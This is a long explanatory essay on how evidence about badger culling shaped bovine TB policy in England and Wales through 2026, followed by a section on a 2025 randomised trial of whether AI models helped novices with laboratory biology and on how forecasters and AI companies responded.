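| Year | Gloucestershire: breakdowns | Rate per 100 herds a year | Somerset: breakdowns | Rate per 100 herds a year |
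|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years before | 30 | 18.4 | 28 | 24.0 |
| Two years before | 23 | 14.3 | 30 | 27.8 |
| Year before culling | 16 | 10.4 | 27 | 25.0 |
| Cull year 1 | 20 | 12.7 | 26 | 23.5 |
| Cull year 2 | 19 | 13.1 | 20 | 17.3 |
| Cull year 3 | 17 | 12.0 | 21 | 19.0 |
| Cull year 4 | 9 | 6.4 | 13 | 12.4 |
| Year 5 | 18 | 13.2 | 12 | 12.1 |

In Gloucestershire the rate had nearly halved before culling began, then stayed at or above its pre-cull level for three years and dropped in the fourth. Eustice compared that fourth year, which had 8 breakdowns, with the year before culling, which had 16. Chance alone could explain the difference, since the 95% interval for the change runs from about 77% lower to 26% higher. The next year the rate was back up to 13.2. Somerset's rate fell more steadily and stayed down, so something probably did improve there, but the cause is not clear from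 these figures.

Two months later, when the BBC questioned the claim, Defra's *Coverage of our bovine TB strategy and the Today Programme on neonicotinoids* (2018) said that Eustice had been "absolutely correct to describe this progress as encouraging". Eustice had also used the word "encouraging", but his critics were objecting to the phrase "delivering results".

Those critics could be selective too. A group of vets argued in Veterinary Times (2018) that culling had not reduced the disease, on the grounds that prevalence, the share of herds under restrictions on a given day, had not changed. Prevalence depends partly on how long each breakdown lasts, so stricter testing can keep it up while new breakdowns fall. Prevalence had also fallen in Somerset, from 9.7% when culling began to 7.2% four years later, while in Gloucestershire it had gone from 7.5% to 7.1%.

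After the bad fifth year, Labour cited a 130% rise in new breakdowns in part of Gloucestershire, from 10 to 23. Full Fact's *Does badger culling work* cautioned against reading much into a single year in one place. Labour measured the rise from the same unusually good period that Eustice had used as his end point.

### Three more studies and two answers

The promised paper, *Assessing effects from four years of industry-led badger culling in England* (Downs, Prosser and colleagues, 2019), came out in October 2019. It again compared cull areas with matched unculled ones, using four years of data from the pilots and two from Dorset. Breakdowns were about two-thirds lower than expected in Gloucestershire and 37% lower in Somerset, with no significant difference in Dorset, according to a newspaper report archived on News Sniffer as *Badger cull linked to fall in bovine TB in two areas*. The data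 stopped at the end of the fourth year, just before the Gloucestershire rate doubled.

Langton, Jones and McGill reached the opposite conclusion in the journal *Veterinary Record* in March 2022. They compared culled with unculled land across the whole high-risk area, using government data for 2009 to 2020, and detected no effect of culling. They attributed the levelling off of the disease to cattle measures, especially the wider use of annual skin tests from 2010. McGill, a vet, had also worked on the 130% figure.

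Within days, Defra published *Rebuttal of claims on TB cull effectiveness* (2022), which described the paper as the work of "anti-cull activists", called its analysis "scientifically flawed" and alleged that it had "manipulated the data" in a way that hid the real effects of culling.

The way researchers group herds can hide an effect. Suppose farmers cull where there are 20 breakdowns per 100 herds a year, but not where there are 12. If culling reduces the higher rate to 12, a researcher comparing the two groups will find no difference, even though culling has prevented two in every five breakdowns where it took place. Pooling also mixes areas in their first year of culling, when nobody expects a benefit, with areas in their fourth. So there were good reasons to doubt a finding of no effect. But "manipulated" suggests dishonesty, and Defra was judging a critic of its own policy.

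Birch, Bakrania and colleagues, also at APHA, tried to get around the grouping problem in a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*. They used 52 areas where culling had started in different years. For each year, they compared the change in breakdowns in areas that had begun culling with the change in areas that had not yet begun. This method, called difference in differences, corrects for constant differences in disease levels between areas. By the fourth year, breakdowns had fallen by 56%, with an interval from 41% to 69%.

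This is the best of the four studies. It uses far more areas, and all of them eventually joined a cull, so it compares similar kinds of places. It still assumes that without culling, disease would have followed the same trend in the early areas as in the later ones. If farmers applied when disease was at its peak, disease would have tended to fall anyway, and the estimated effect of culling would include that fall.

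The study also measured the effect of everything the government did in cull areas, including the advice and the blood tests, which started after the second year. Birch and colleagues could not separate the effects of these measures from the effect of killing badgers. If badgers caused only 30–40% of breakdowns, as the Independent Scientific Group had estimated, killing every badger could not have reduced breakdowns by 56%, so the cattle measures must have contributed. If badgers caused more breakdowns than the group thought, culling might explain most of the reduction. The data from the roll-out fit either explanation, and better statistical methods could not show which is right because the blood tests were always introduced in the same places as the culls.

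### The 2018 review and the 2020 plan

Michael Gove, then environment secretary, had commissioned a review of the whole strategy in February 2018. Sir Charles Godfray, who had led the 2004 review of the badger trial, chaired it. The campaigning news site The Canary reported that he was "explicitly asked" not to examine data from the current culls (*After spending 40m the governments new badger cull review appears to confirm*, 2018). The reviewers therefore had to advise on the next phase of the policy using results from a trial that had ended thirteen years earlier, while ministers were already citing the newer figures in public.

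The review appeared on 13 November 2018. Godfray's panel accepted that culling had a real but modest effect and thought it highly desirable to move from killing badgers to vaccinating them. It criticised farmers more strongly, saying that their trade in cattle from risky herds and their poor precautions were holding back control of the disease. Krebs called the review "a valuable, impartial summary of the current evidence".

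The government took sixteen months to respond. On 5 March 2020 it announced that it would begin to phase out intensive culling over the next few years, expand badger vaccination and develop a cattle vaccine. Culling would remain available where badgers were clearly spreading the disease. Ministers cited the reductions that Downs and colleagues had reported in Gloucestershire and Somerset as proof that the policy had worked.

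Ministers thus announced that culling would end while citing evidence that they said supported it. These positions are consistent, because someone can believe that culling reduces the disease and still not want to kill tens of thousands of badgers every year indefinitely. Godfray's panel had given ministers a respectable way to say so. The decision did not depend on which of the studies was right. Natural England went on licensing new areas that autumn, and in 2021 ministers made 2022 the last year for new intensive licences, so farmers were still culling at the end of 2023.

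## 2024 to 2026: the trial data are reanalysed and England stops culling

In July 2024 Torgerson and colleagues argued that the badger trial had never given good evidence that culling reduces cattle tuberculosis. The cull licences in the worst-affected parts of England expired eighteen months later, but ministers had decided to phase out culling before anyone published a reanalysis.

### The promise came first

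| Date | Reanalysis of the trial | Policy in England |
|---|---|---|
| March 2020 | | Government announces that it will phase out intensive culling |
| 2022 | Torgerson and colleagues post a draft online | Last new licences for intensive culling |
| June 2024 | | Labour's manifesto promises to end the cull |
| 15 July 2024 | Torgerson and colleagues publish | |
| 21 August 2024 | Mills and colleagues publish a defence of the trial's findings | |
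| 30 August 2024 | | New Labour government says that culling will end by 2029 |
| June 2025 | Torgerson and colleagues reply | |
| September 2025 | Official review panel publishes its own reanalysis | |
| January 2026 | | Licences expire in the High Risk and Edge Areas |

When ministers announced in 2020 that culling would end, they cited evidence that it had worked. Labour's 2024 manifesto called the cull "ineffective", a word that the 2022 draft may have encouraged. The two governments adopted much the same policy despite reading the evidence in opposite ways, which suggests that neither reading determined the policy.

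The government announced that it would end the cull on 30 August (Brown, *Government to end badger cull with new bovine TB eradication strategy*), nine days after the defence of the trial's findings. Defra's *Government announces TB Eradication Strategy refresh to end the badger cull* (2024) introduced the plan with the number of animals killed in the previous decade, more than 278,000 cattle and 230,000 badgers. According to BBC News' *Badger culling to end in England within five years*, the Badger Trust objected that culls already licensed would go ahead, and the National Farmers' Union said culling had worked and the government should not rule it out.

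### Breakdowns or breakdown rates

Both sides of the statistical dispute work mainly from the same twenty numbers, the counts of confirmed herd breakdowns in the ten proactively culled areas and the ten matched unculled areas up to 4 September 2005. The culled areas had 404 breakdowns among 1,201 herds and the unculled areas had 478 among 1,268, so the culled areas had 11% fewer per herd. But in the three years before the trial the culled areas had 8% more breakdowns per herd, so a fair comparison has to adjust for that earlier difference.

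The trial's scientists made that adjustment in 2006 with an equation of this form:

log(expected breakdowns) = triplet + culling + *a* × log(herds) + *b* × log(earlier breakdowns)

The triplet term gives each matched set its own level of disease, and the culling term is the effect of interest. The scientists estimated *a* and *b* from the data, which gave a 19% cut in breakdowns and a value of 0.05 for *a*.

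Torgerson and colleagues object to that value of *a*. Taken alone, it means that doubling the number of herds in an area raises breakdowns by less than 4%, which they consider biologically implausible. The usual practice is to fix *a* at 1, so that twice as many herds means twice as many breakdowns and the equation compares rates. When they did this and widened the interval to allow for extra variation between areas, the estimated cut in breakdowns shrank to 14% and was no longer statistically significant, with an interval from 31% fewer breakdowns to 9% more.

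This objection is weaker than it sounds, because the equation also contains earlier breakdowns. Suppose that two areas each had 20 breakdowns before the trial, one among 100 herds and the other among 200. If both keep their old rates, they will again have equal numbers of breakdowns. Once the earlier breakdowns are known, the number of herds adds no information, so *a* should be close to zero.

Fixing *a* at 1 makes the predictions for larger areas less plausible. Common sense suggests that an area with twice the herds and twice the earlier breakdowns should have twice as many new ones. The 2006 equation predicts 2.4 times as many, while Torgerson's version, in which *b* is 0.74, predicts 2^1.74, or 3.3 times as many.

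Mills, Woodroffe and Donnelly (2024), in *An extensive re-evaluation of evidence and analyses of the Randomised Badger Culling*, reply that fixing *a* imposes an assumption that the data may not support. They ran six equations with a culling term, including ones that Torgerson's team had proposed, and set aside a simple linear one as statistically inappropriate. The other five gave cuts of between 14% and 19%, and four of the five were significant. Three of those four are close variants of the 2006 equation, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The fourth does fix *a* at 1, using herds multiplied by years of observation, and gives a cut of 13.7%, with an interval from 0.4% to 25.2%.

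Neither team is neutral. Woodroffe and Donnelly helped run the trial, and Torgerson's co-author Langton led the 2022 study that found no effect from the later culls.

### Thirteen estimates from twenty numbers

Torgerson's second criticism is harder to answer. The 2006 equation estimates 13 quantities, ten of them just to describe the triplets, from 20 data points. An equation that flexible can fit chance variation in addition to real patterns, a fault called overfitting.

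Torgerson and colleagues chose between equations using AICc, a score that improves with a closer fit and worsens with each estimated quantity. Lower scores are better. The penalty for estimated quantities includes a correction for small samples, 2*k*(*k* + 1)/(*n* − *k* − 1), where *k* is the number of estimated quantities and *n* the number of data points. Before the correction, a version of the 2006 equation with 14 quantities scores 133, and a simple equation with four quantities and no culling term scores 152. The correction adds 84 points to the first and fewer than 3 to the second, so the simple equation has the better final score, 154 against 217.

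The simple equation also predicted breakdowns more accurately than the original when each was fitted to nineteen areas and tested on the one left out. Torgerson, Hartnack and colleagues (2025), in *Randomised Badger Culling Trial*, report a typical error of 8.8 breakdowns for the simple equation and 10.0 for the original.

Mills and colleagues prefer a different score, BIC, on which lower is better and the original equation wins by 147 to 155. They argue that AICc measures prediction, whereas the trial was meant to estimate an effect. Torgerson and colleagues reply that a trial meant to guide policy ought to predict. They also call the gap in BIC inconsequential, though statisticians usually treat a gap of eight points as strong evidence.

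The better defence of the 2006 analysis is that the trial's scientists set out their approach before they collected the data, and an independent auditor checked it. They also assigned the treatments at random within each triplet, which is a good reason to keep the triplets in the model. Anyone who picks a model after seeing the results has many chances to favour one result. Torgerson and colleagues found the audit unconvincing and point out that one analysis the auditor recommended would have had to estimate at least 20 quantities from the 20 data points.

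With so few data, an equation often predicts better without a term for a real but modest effect, so a good score for the simple equation is not evidence that the effect is zero. When Torgerson and colleagues averaged over several equations, their interval ran from 28% fewer breakdowns to 9% more, which includes the original estimate of a 19% reduction. Their statement in the text that the evidence is insufficient is defensible, but their title, *Absence of effects*, overstates their results.

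The areas can also be compared directly, without choosing an equation. Torgerson and colleagues note that the culled area had the lower breakdown rate in only six of the ten triplets, and that in one of the other four its rate was more than double that of its match. (They call this a 236% increase, but 10.4% a year is about 136% more than 4.4%.) That culled area's rate was also more than double its match's before the trial began. When each area is compared with its own earlier rate, the culled area did better than its match in eight of the ten triplets. If culling made no difference, a result at least that favourable would occur by chance about one time in eighteen. This is a crude test because it ignores the size of the differences.

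### Confirmed breakdowns or all of them

The trial's main outcome counted only confirmed breakdowns. A breakdown is unconfirmed when an animal fails the skin test but nobody finds the disease after slaughter. The trial's scientists reported in 2006 that culling had no detectable effect on confirmed and unconfirmed breakdowns combined, and nobody in the present dispute has overturned that finding.

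Torgerson and colleagues think the combined count is the right one. They put the skin test's specificity, the share of healthy animals it correctly clears, at 100%, whereas ordinary meat inspection finds 46% of infected animals and a detailed post-mortem 76%. If those figures are right, the unconfirmed herds were infected too, and leaving them out discards real cases. Their interval for the effect of culling on all breakdowns runs from 23% fewer to 10% more. They call this the trial's one robust conclusion because it does not depend on the choice of statistical method.

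The argument depends on the 100% figure, and small departures from it matter because vets test so many animals. If the test wrongly flagged one healthy animal in 5,000, a herd of 150 would have a 3% chance of a false breakdown at each yearly test. The unculled areas had about 8 confirmed breakdowns per 100 herds a year. False breakdowns at a rate of 3 per 100 would dilute any measured effect of culling, because killing badgers cannot prevent them.

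Mills and colleagues kept to confirmed breakdowns and put the combined results in their supplementary material. This was consistent with the trial's design, but it left their opponents' best point largely unanswered. Torgerson's interval for all breakdowns is centred on a cut of about 8%, so the combined data are compatible with either a diluted benefit or none.

### Probabilities and coding errors

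Mills and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which starts with a range of plausible effects and updates it with the data. Unlike an ordinary confidence interval, this gives a probability that culling helped. The probability that proactive culling reduced confirmed breakdowns inside the culled areas was between 91.2% and 99.5%, depending on the model. For the years after culling stopped, up to March 2013, it was between 97% and 100%.

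In their 2025 reply, Torgerson and colleagues reported errors in five of the eight Bayesian models. Two of those five produced the ends of the headline range, 91.2% and 99.5%. The model that gave 91.2% should have compared rates, but a coding mistake left out the term needed to do so. The published results of the model that gave 99.5% do not match its code.

The second complaint seems right from the paper alone. The 95% interval for that model runs from 24.7% fewer breakdowns to no change. That leaves about a 2.5% chance that culling increased breakdowns, so the probability of benefit is about 97.5%, and a caption in the same paper gives 97.6%. Without the two disputed models, the remaining two that estimate a culling effect with Mills's preferred settings give probabilities of benefit of 91.8% and 97.5%. The errors are embarrassing in a paper written to settle a dispute, but they hardly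 change its conclusion. These probabilities hold only if the model is right, and the two teams disagree about that.

The evidence that culling increased breakdowns on neighbouring land is less secure. In a companion paper, Mills and colleagues put the probability of such an increase at between 93.2% and 98.3%, but they concede that an equation with no culling term fitted the data well and beat the others on several measures. When Torgerson and colleagues corrected the code of one model so that it compared rates, the estimated increase fell from 27% to 10%. They consider perturbation an artefact of unsuitable analysis. Their reanalysis therefore challenges an argument that opponents of culling had relied on for twenty years, as well as the claimed benefit of culling.

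Mills and colleagues found no effect on neighbouring land after culling stopped. They take this as support for the view that culling caused harm there during the trial, since the disturbance to badgers should fade once culling ends. But the finding would fit equally well if culling had never affected neighbouring land.

### The 2025 review update

The government had meanwhile asked Sir Charles Godfray's panel, whose five members included the statistician Sir Bernard Silverman, to update its 2018 review. In *Bovine TB strategy review update*, Godfray, Hewinson and colleagues (2025) accepted Torgerson's argument that analysts should work with rates, but said that Torgerson's team had not fully applied it. They considered the odds that a herd breaks down the natural quantity to model.

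Their method compares each area's odds of a breakdown with its odds before the trial, which avoids the problem with *a* and *b*. Culling multiplied the odds by 0.75. In the unculled areas 37.7% of herds had a breakdown, which is odds of 0.605. Multiplying by 0.75 gives odds of 0.454, or a probability of 31.1%, which is a relative cut of 17.5%. The interval for that cut runs from 3.1% to 30.3%. The effect is significant at the usual 5% level but not at the stricter 0.5% level that the 2006 analysis met.

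Two professors from outside the panel refereed this work, but it has limits. A herd can break down more than once in six years, so breakdowns are not strictly a share of herds. All four equations the panel compared, with and without the culling term, included the triplets, so the panel did not test the simple equation that Torgerson's team prefers. The best equation with a culling term had an AICc of 173.6, almost the same as the 173.9 for the best one without it (lower is better).

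The panel concluded that the trial provides some evidence that culling reduced confirmed breakdowns, but weaker evidence than the first analyses suggested. That seems the fairest reading of the dispute, because the best estimate of the reduction has barely changed in twenty years, from 19% to 17.5%, while confidence that it is above zero has fallen. The panel declined to choose between confirmed and total breakdowns and asked for more research on the question.

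The panel also doubted that further argument over the trial was worthwhile. Later culls differed so much from the trial's that the trial now offers "limited (if any) insights" into whether to include culling in a control programme. Together with the accompanying blood tests and other measures, the later culls had clearly reduced disease. The panel could not separate the effects of these measures statistically, but thought it reasonable to conclude that culling had contributed.

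The panel relied more on a newer kind of evidence, whole genome sequencing, to assess the role of badgers. Researchers read the full DNA of bacteria from cattle and badgers and infer from small differences which animals infected which. One study of 1,442 samples collected during the trial found that badgers infected cattle about twice as often as cattle infected badgers, though infection within each species was much more common than between them. A Northern Irish study found that cattle infected badgers considerably more often than the reverse. The share of cattle infections that come from badgers probably varies from place to place, so a single national percentage cannot describe it.

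The panel complained that people had misrepresented its 2018 review as for or against culling. The 2025 update got similar treatment. Protect the Wild (2025), a campaign group, presented the panel's acceptance of rates as proof that the 2006 modelling was wrong, and the new estimate as an attempt to rescue that modelling. In Born Free's *New Bovine TB review fails to address critical issues* (2025), the Badger Trust and Born Free welcomed the proposals for more cattle testing but objected that the panel still held badgers partly responsible for the disease's persistence.

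### The end of licensed culling

By July 2025 contractors had killed 247,278 badgers under 73 licences, more than twenty times the number killed in the trial. The UK government (2026) told the Council of Europe in April 2026 that the last 20 licences in the High Risk Area and the surrounding Edge Area had expired in January, and that its policy allowed no more there. One licence remained, in Cumbria, where the disease is rare. In June a minister told Parliament that nobody had authorised culling under it for 2026 and that Natural England would revoke it, according to Hansard.

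On 5 November 2026 the government adopted a strategy to rid England of the disease by 2038 without returning to culling. It hopes to start vaccinating cattle by 2030 and plans to vaccinate badgers in priority areas (Headwaters Wire, *Government adopts strategy to make England bovine TB-free by 2038*, 2026). A group of outside experts had recommended the strategy in June, and its working groups drew on the panel's update (TB Hub, *2026 recommended bovine TB strategy*, 2026). The reanalyses therefore eventually reached policy, as background to a decision ministers had already made.

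The government also announced that new breakdowns had fallen by a fifth in a year. Farmers Weekly's *Can England's updated TB strategy deliver by 2038?* reports that the share of herds under restrictions had dropped to 3.3% by March 2026, the lowest since 2007. Opponents of culling can use these figures to argue that the disease is falling without it, while supporters can argue that the benefit lasts for years after the last cull, as it did in the trial.

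The strategy leaves open the possibility of killing badgers. Headwaters Wire, which uses AI to help write its reports, says that the strategy recommends a framework for future decisions on lethal control. Ministers' own words also left room for future culling. The minister said in June that no new licences could be issued "under that policy", and the UK government's *Government welcomes expert led recommendations for a new bovine TB eradication strategy* refers to moving away from "widespread" culling. Natural England issued its licences under the Protection of Badgers Act 1992, and a later government could write a new policy under the same law.

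Culling is most likely to be used against a local outbreak in a part of England that is normally free of bovine TB. Godfray's panel thought losing the option to cull would matter most there, because officials need to eliminate an infection before it becomes established in badgers. In one such hotspot, south of Penrith in Cumbria, 11% of the 369 badgers killed in 2018 were infected. By 2020 tests found no infected badgers, and officials switched to vaccination. In another, on the borders of Lincolnshire, Nottinghamshire and Leicestershire, infection in badgers fell from 24.5% to 4.3% between 2020 and 2024, but breakdowns in cattle stayed high. Officials tightened cattle testing in both places at the same time as culling, so neither case shows how culling affected TB in cattle.

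A framework could still repeat the failure of 1986, when the Dunnet review set a trigger without making clear which area its percentages covered. A useful framework would have to specify how much infection, in which animals and over what area, would justify a cull.

### Wales

The Welsh government had the same trial results and twice made the opposite decision from England. In April 2008, three months before Benn refused to license culling, it announced a plan to cull badgers in a pilot area, later fixed in north Pembrokeshire. The Badger Trust went to court, and in July 2010 the Court of Appeal quashed the order authorising the cull because it covered all of Wales, although ministers had consulted on culling only in the pilot area. Ministers made a narrower order in 2011, but a new Labour government took office that year, paused the plan and had scientists review the evidence. In March 2012,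 while the coalition in England was preparing its own pilots, the Welsh government decided to vaccinate the Pembrokeshire badgers instead.

The effect of vaccinating badgers on cattle disease was hard to measure, as it had been for culling. Godfray and colleagues report that cattle disease fell in the Pembrokeshire area while badgers there were being vaccinated, but it also fell in the comparison areas, and the project was not designed to test the effect on cattle. Across Wales, about 94.6% of herds were free of the disease in late 2023, according to Mills and colleagues, although new breakdowns had risen by 6.4% in a year.

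On 24 November 2026, nineteen days after England adopted its strategy, the Welsh Government promised a policy based on cattle, people and wildlife in *'New and pragmatic' approach to help Wales become TB free*. FarmingUK's *Wales signals major bovine TB policy shift as 2041 target at risk* (2026) describes this as putting more emphasis on wildlife measures, after warnings that Wales might miss its eradication target. Welsh ministers decided against a mass cull but left open the possibility of a pilot that would remove some badgers.

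Northern Ireland has already tried a limited form of removal. Between 2014 and 2018, in a 100 km² area of County Down, staff trapped badgers, tested them on the spot, killed those that tested positive and vaccinated the rest. The project cost £1 million to £1.5 million a year. Infection in the badgers fell from 14% to 2%, but the effect on herd breakdowns was unclear. Godfray's panel thinks this was probably because most breakdowns there came from other cattle. Torgerson and colleagues cite the same project as evidence that controlling the disease in badgers does little for cattle anywhere.

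## An AI field trial with a mixed result: novices in the laboratory, 2025

People were still disputing the badger trial's results twenty years after its last cull, but trials of AI models go out of date much faster. In the summer of 2025 the American research nonprofit Active Site tested whether AI models help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus. This was an uplift trial, a randomised experiment that measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance on a task. The result was mixed, and AI companies had released newer models before the paper came out.

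By early 2025, models were outscoring biologists on written tests. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, wrote in a post for the evaluation nonprofit METR that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. But a written test cannot show whether a model can guide an untrained person through weeks of practical work. Earlier trials had mostly asked people to write plans. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the evidence, describes two, by OpenAI and the research organisation RAND, neither of which found a statistically significant gain from AI.

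### Eight weeks of laboratory work

Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' practice in the relevant techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked alone, without instruction, for 39 four-hour sessions.

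The trial had five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a low-risk virus. The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was whether a participant completed all three.

The companies' safety filters were off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than what the public could get from them. All participants took a four-hour course in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. They knew which group they were in, as the farmers in the badger trial did, but the staff who judged their samples did not. The researchers lowered the pass mark for one task after the study ended but before they knew which results belonged to which group.

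Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, a small fraction of the badger trial's £49 million and within the range he gives for building a major written test of biological knowledge. Finding people who could run the trial was harder than funding it, since four of them had to work on it for more than a year. The money came from two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI companies. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication, although Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design. Because no ministry had commissioned the trial, the government did not have to respond to it.

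### Nine successes among 153 people

Only nine people completed all three core tasks, four with AI and five without. The table gives the success rates and their ratio, which is above 1 when the group with AI did better. The intervals for single tasks are approximations based on the published rates.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
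| Growing cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.6) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.4 to 1.7) |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 1.5 (0.7 to 3.3) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.9 to 1.2) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 1.6 (0.5 to 4.6) |

The interval for the main outcome is so wide that AI could have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. If two more people with AI had succeeded, their group would have come out ahead. The badger trial recorded 882 herd breakdowns in its ten proactively culled areas and the ten unculled areas matched with them, and people still argued about whether that was enough.

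The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a trial is weak evidence that there was no difference.

The best evidence that AI helped comes from the cell-growing task. People with AI succeeded more often, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. However, excluding people who dropped out loses some of the protection against bias that random assignment gives, and comparing several tasks in several ways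 can be expected to produce an occasional significant result by chance.

Hong and colleagues also broke the tasks into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The group with AI was ahead at 21 of 22 steps. (Active Site's summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, gives 16 of 17.) The steps follow one another, so a group that is ahead at the second step of a task will usually be ahead at the third. The 21 leads are therefore weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be.

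After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers devised a Bayesian model that pooled all the tasks. They estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of some benefit was about 86%. An analysis devised after the results are known calls for caution, but the other statistical models they tried gave similar overall estimates. The most reasonable conclusion is that mid-2025 AI models probably helped beginners a little and probably did not triple their chances of success.

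Participants with AI rated its help lower in the eighth week than in the second, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

### What forecasters had expected

Before the results were known, researchers asked 77 people to forecast them: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares their median forecasts with the results.

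| | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, though with only 17 virologists the ranking is uncertain. All three groups expected AI to help more than it appeared to, which is partly why a statistically weak result attracted so much attention. Without the forecasts, readers could have called the result obvious whether the effect was large or small.

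The survey also asked how likely it was that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median answer fell from 0.3% before the results to 0.2% afterwards, a modest change that suits the limited evidence. Of the 65 people who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it.

The forecasters then considered possible results of a repeat trial. If 25% of people with AI and 5% of those without it completed the core tasks, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%. This exercise is close to the advance planning that the Royal Statistical Society found missing from the badger trial. But the forecasters were only stating what they would believe, and nobody in the survey had committed to act on a 25% result.

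### Two accurate summaries

The paper's abstract reports that AI gave beginners no significant help in completing the work, but also that it helped them at several steps. Either finding is misleading if quoted alone. From the first, readers could mistake a trial with nine successes for proof of safety. The second leaves out that getting further with a task did not lead to more people finishing the whole sequence.

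Quantum Zeitgeist's *Llms Show 69% Cell Culture Success for Novices* used the result most favourable to AI in its headline. The figure is correct, but 55% of people without AI also succeeded at that task, and a headline with both numbers would have been much less striking. The September review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, did better, reporting in one sentence no significant improvement in task completion but modest gains in intermediate progress.

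The same review compares the trial with another from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which beginners did biology tasks on a computer. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, also compares the two trials. The obvious explanation for the contrast is that models are good at biology on a screen but cannot supply hands-on skill.

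That explanation now looks incomplete. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) report in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that some readers thought the result confirmed the importance of hands-on skill, while others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough. Their team, from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and RAND, checked these explanations by reading the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models.

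Rodriguez and colleagues looked closely at the DNA task, the only one where the group with AI did worse. The original analysis had recorded 56 people in that group as having chosen the right materials, of whom 12 (21%) succeeded. According to the notebooks, only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked. If all 12 successes came from those 29, the success rate at the practical stage was 41%. Many failures therefore happened before hand skills mattered, and the models had often given the wrong advice. People who chose correctly may also have been more capable in other ways, so 41% is probably too high for an average beginner. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

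What held the novices back affects how long the trial's result will stay valid. If they mainly lacked hand skills, better models would not solve the problem quickly, and the null result might hold for years. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the result may already be out of date.

### New models and more capable users

By Righetti's count, four frontier models came out during the trial. The researchers gave participants two of them as they appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5 on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the trial ended. The AI in the trial was therefore a changing mixture of models, and the results don't show how any one of them performed.

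The trial's paper came out in February 2026, almost six months after the last session. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models are improving quickly at tasks relevant to AI research, and that this progress is getting harder to measure. Ability in biology need not improve at the same rate, but a trial that takes a year to prepare, run and publish will describe models that companies have since replaced. AI models change within months, whereas badgers changed little between 1998 and 2005, and the badger trial's results became harder to apply over a few years because farmers culled differently.

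Righetti proposes running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the quick written tests that companies can run on every new model. He adds that this works only if a company can still tighten its safeguards after a worrying result. Once a company has published a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone may have a copy, and the company cannot take it back.

The trial's other limit is that it tested only beginners. Its null result does not cover experts, who can ask more precise questions and notice wrong answers. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that even people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than beginners do. The trial addressed the danger that AI might enable someone with no experience to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do, but not the danger that it might help a team of trained scientists do something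 new. The second danger is much harder to test because experts are difficult to recruit, there is no agreed measure of success for novel research, and the research itself could be dangerous. Righetti wants people to start piloting trials with experts now.

Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. They also note that the participants received a stocked laboratory and did not have to set one up. That made the task easier than it would be in real life, but the eight-week limit made it harder in another respect.

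### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

On 22 May 2025, five weeks before the trial's first session, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, including stronger protection against theft of the model and filters to block a narrow range of requests related to weapons. Its policy required these safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established whether Opus 4 could do this. It applied the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out, as it had for earlier models.

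Opus 4 was one of the models that Active Site then gave its participants, with the filters off. The trial does not show that Anthropic had been too cautious. The results came nine months after the decision, they covered beginners working for eight weeks, and the interval for the main outcome included the possibility that AI more than doubled the success rate. If Anthropic had had the paper in May, it could have said that a very large effect was unlikely, but it could not have ruled out a significant one.

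The decision resembles the halt to reactive culling in 2003, which ministers also based on uncertain evidence of harm. In both cases, waiting risked much more harm than acting too early. Anthropic could relax its filters later, and their main drawback in the meantime was that the model would sometimes refuse legitimate scientific questions. Righetti argues that companies should build such safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them, partly because they take months to develop and they improve with use.

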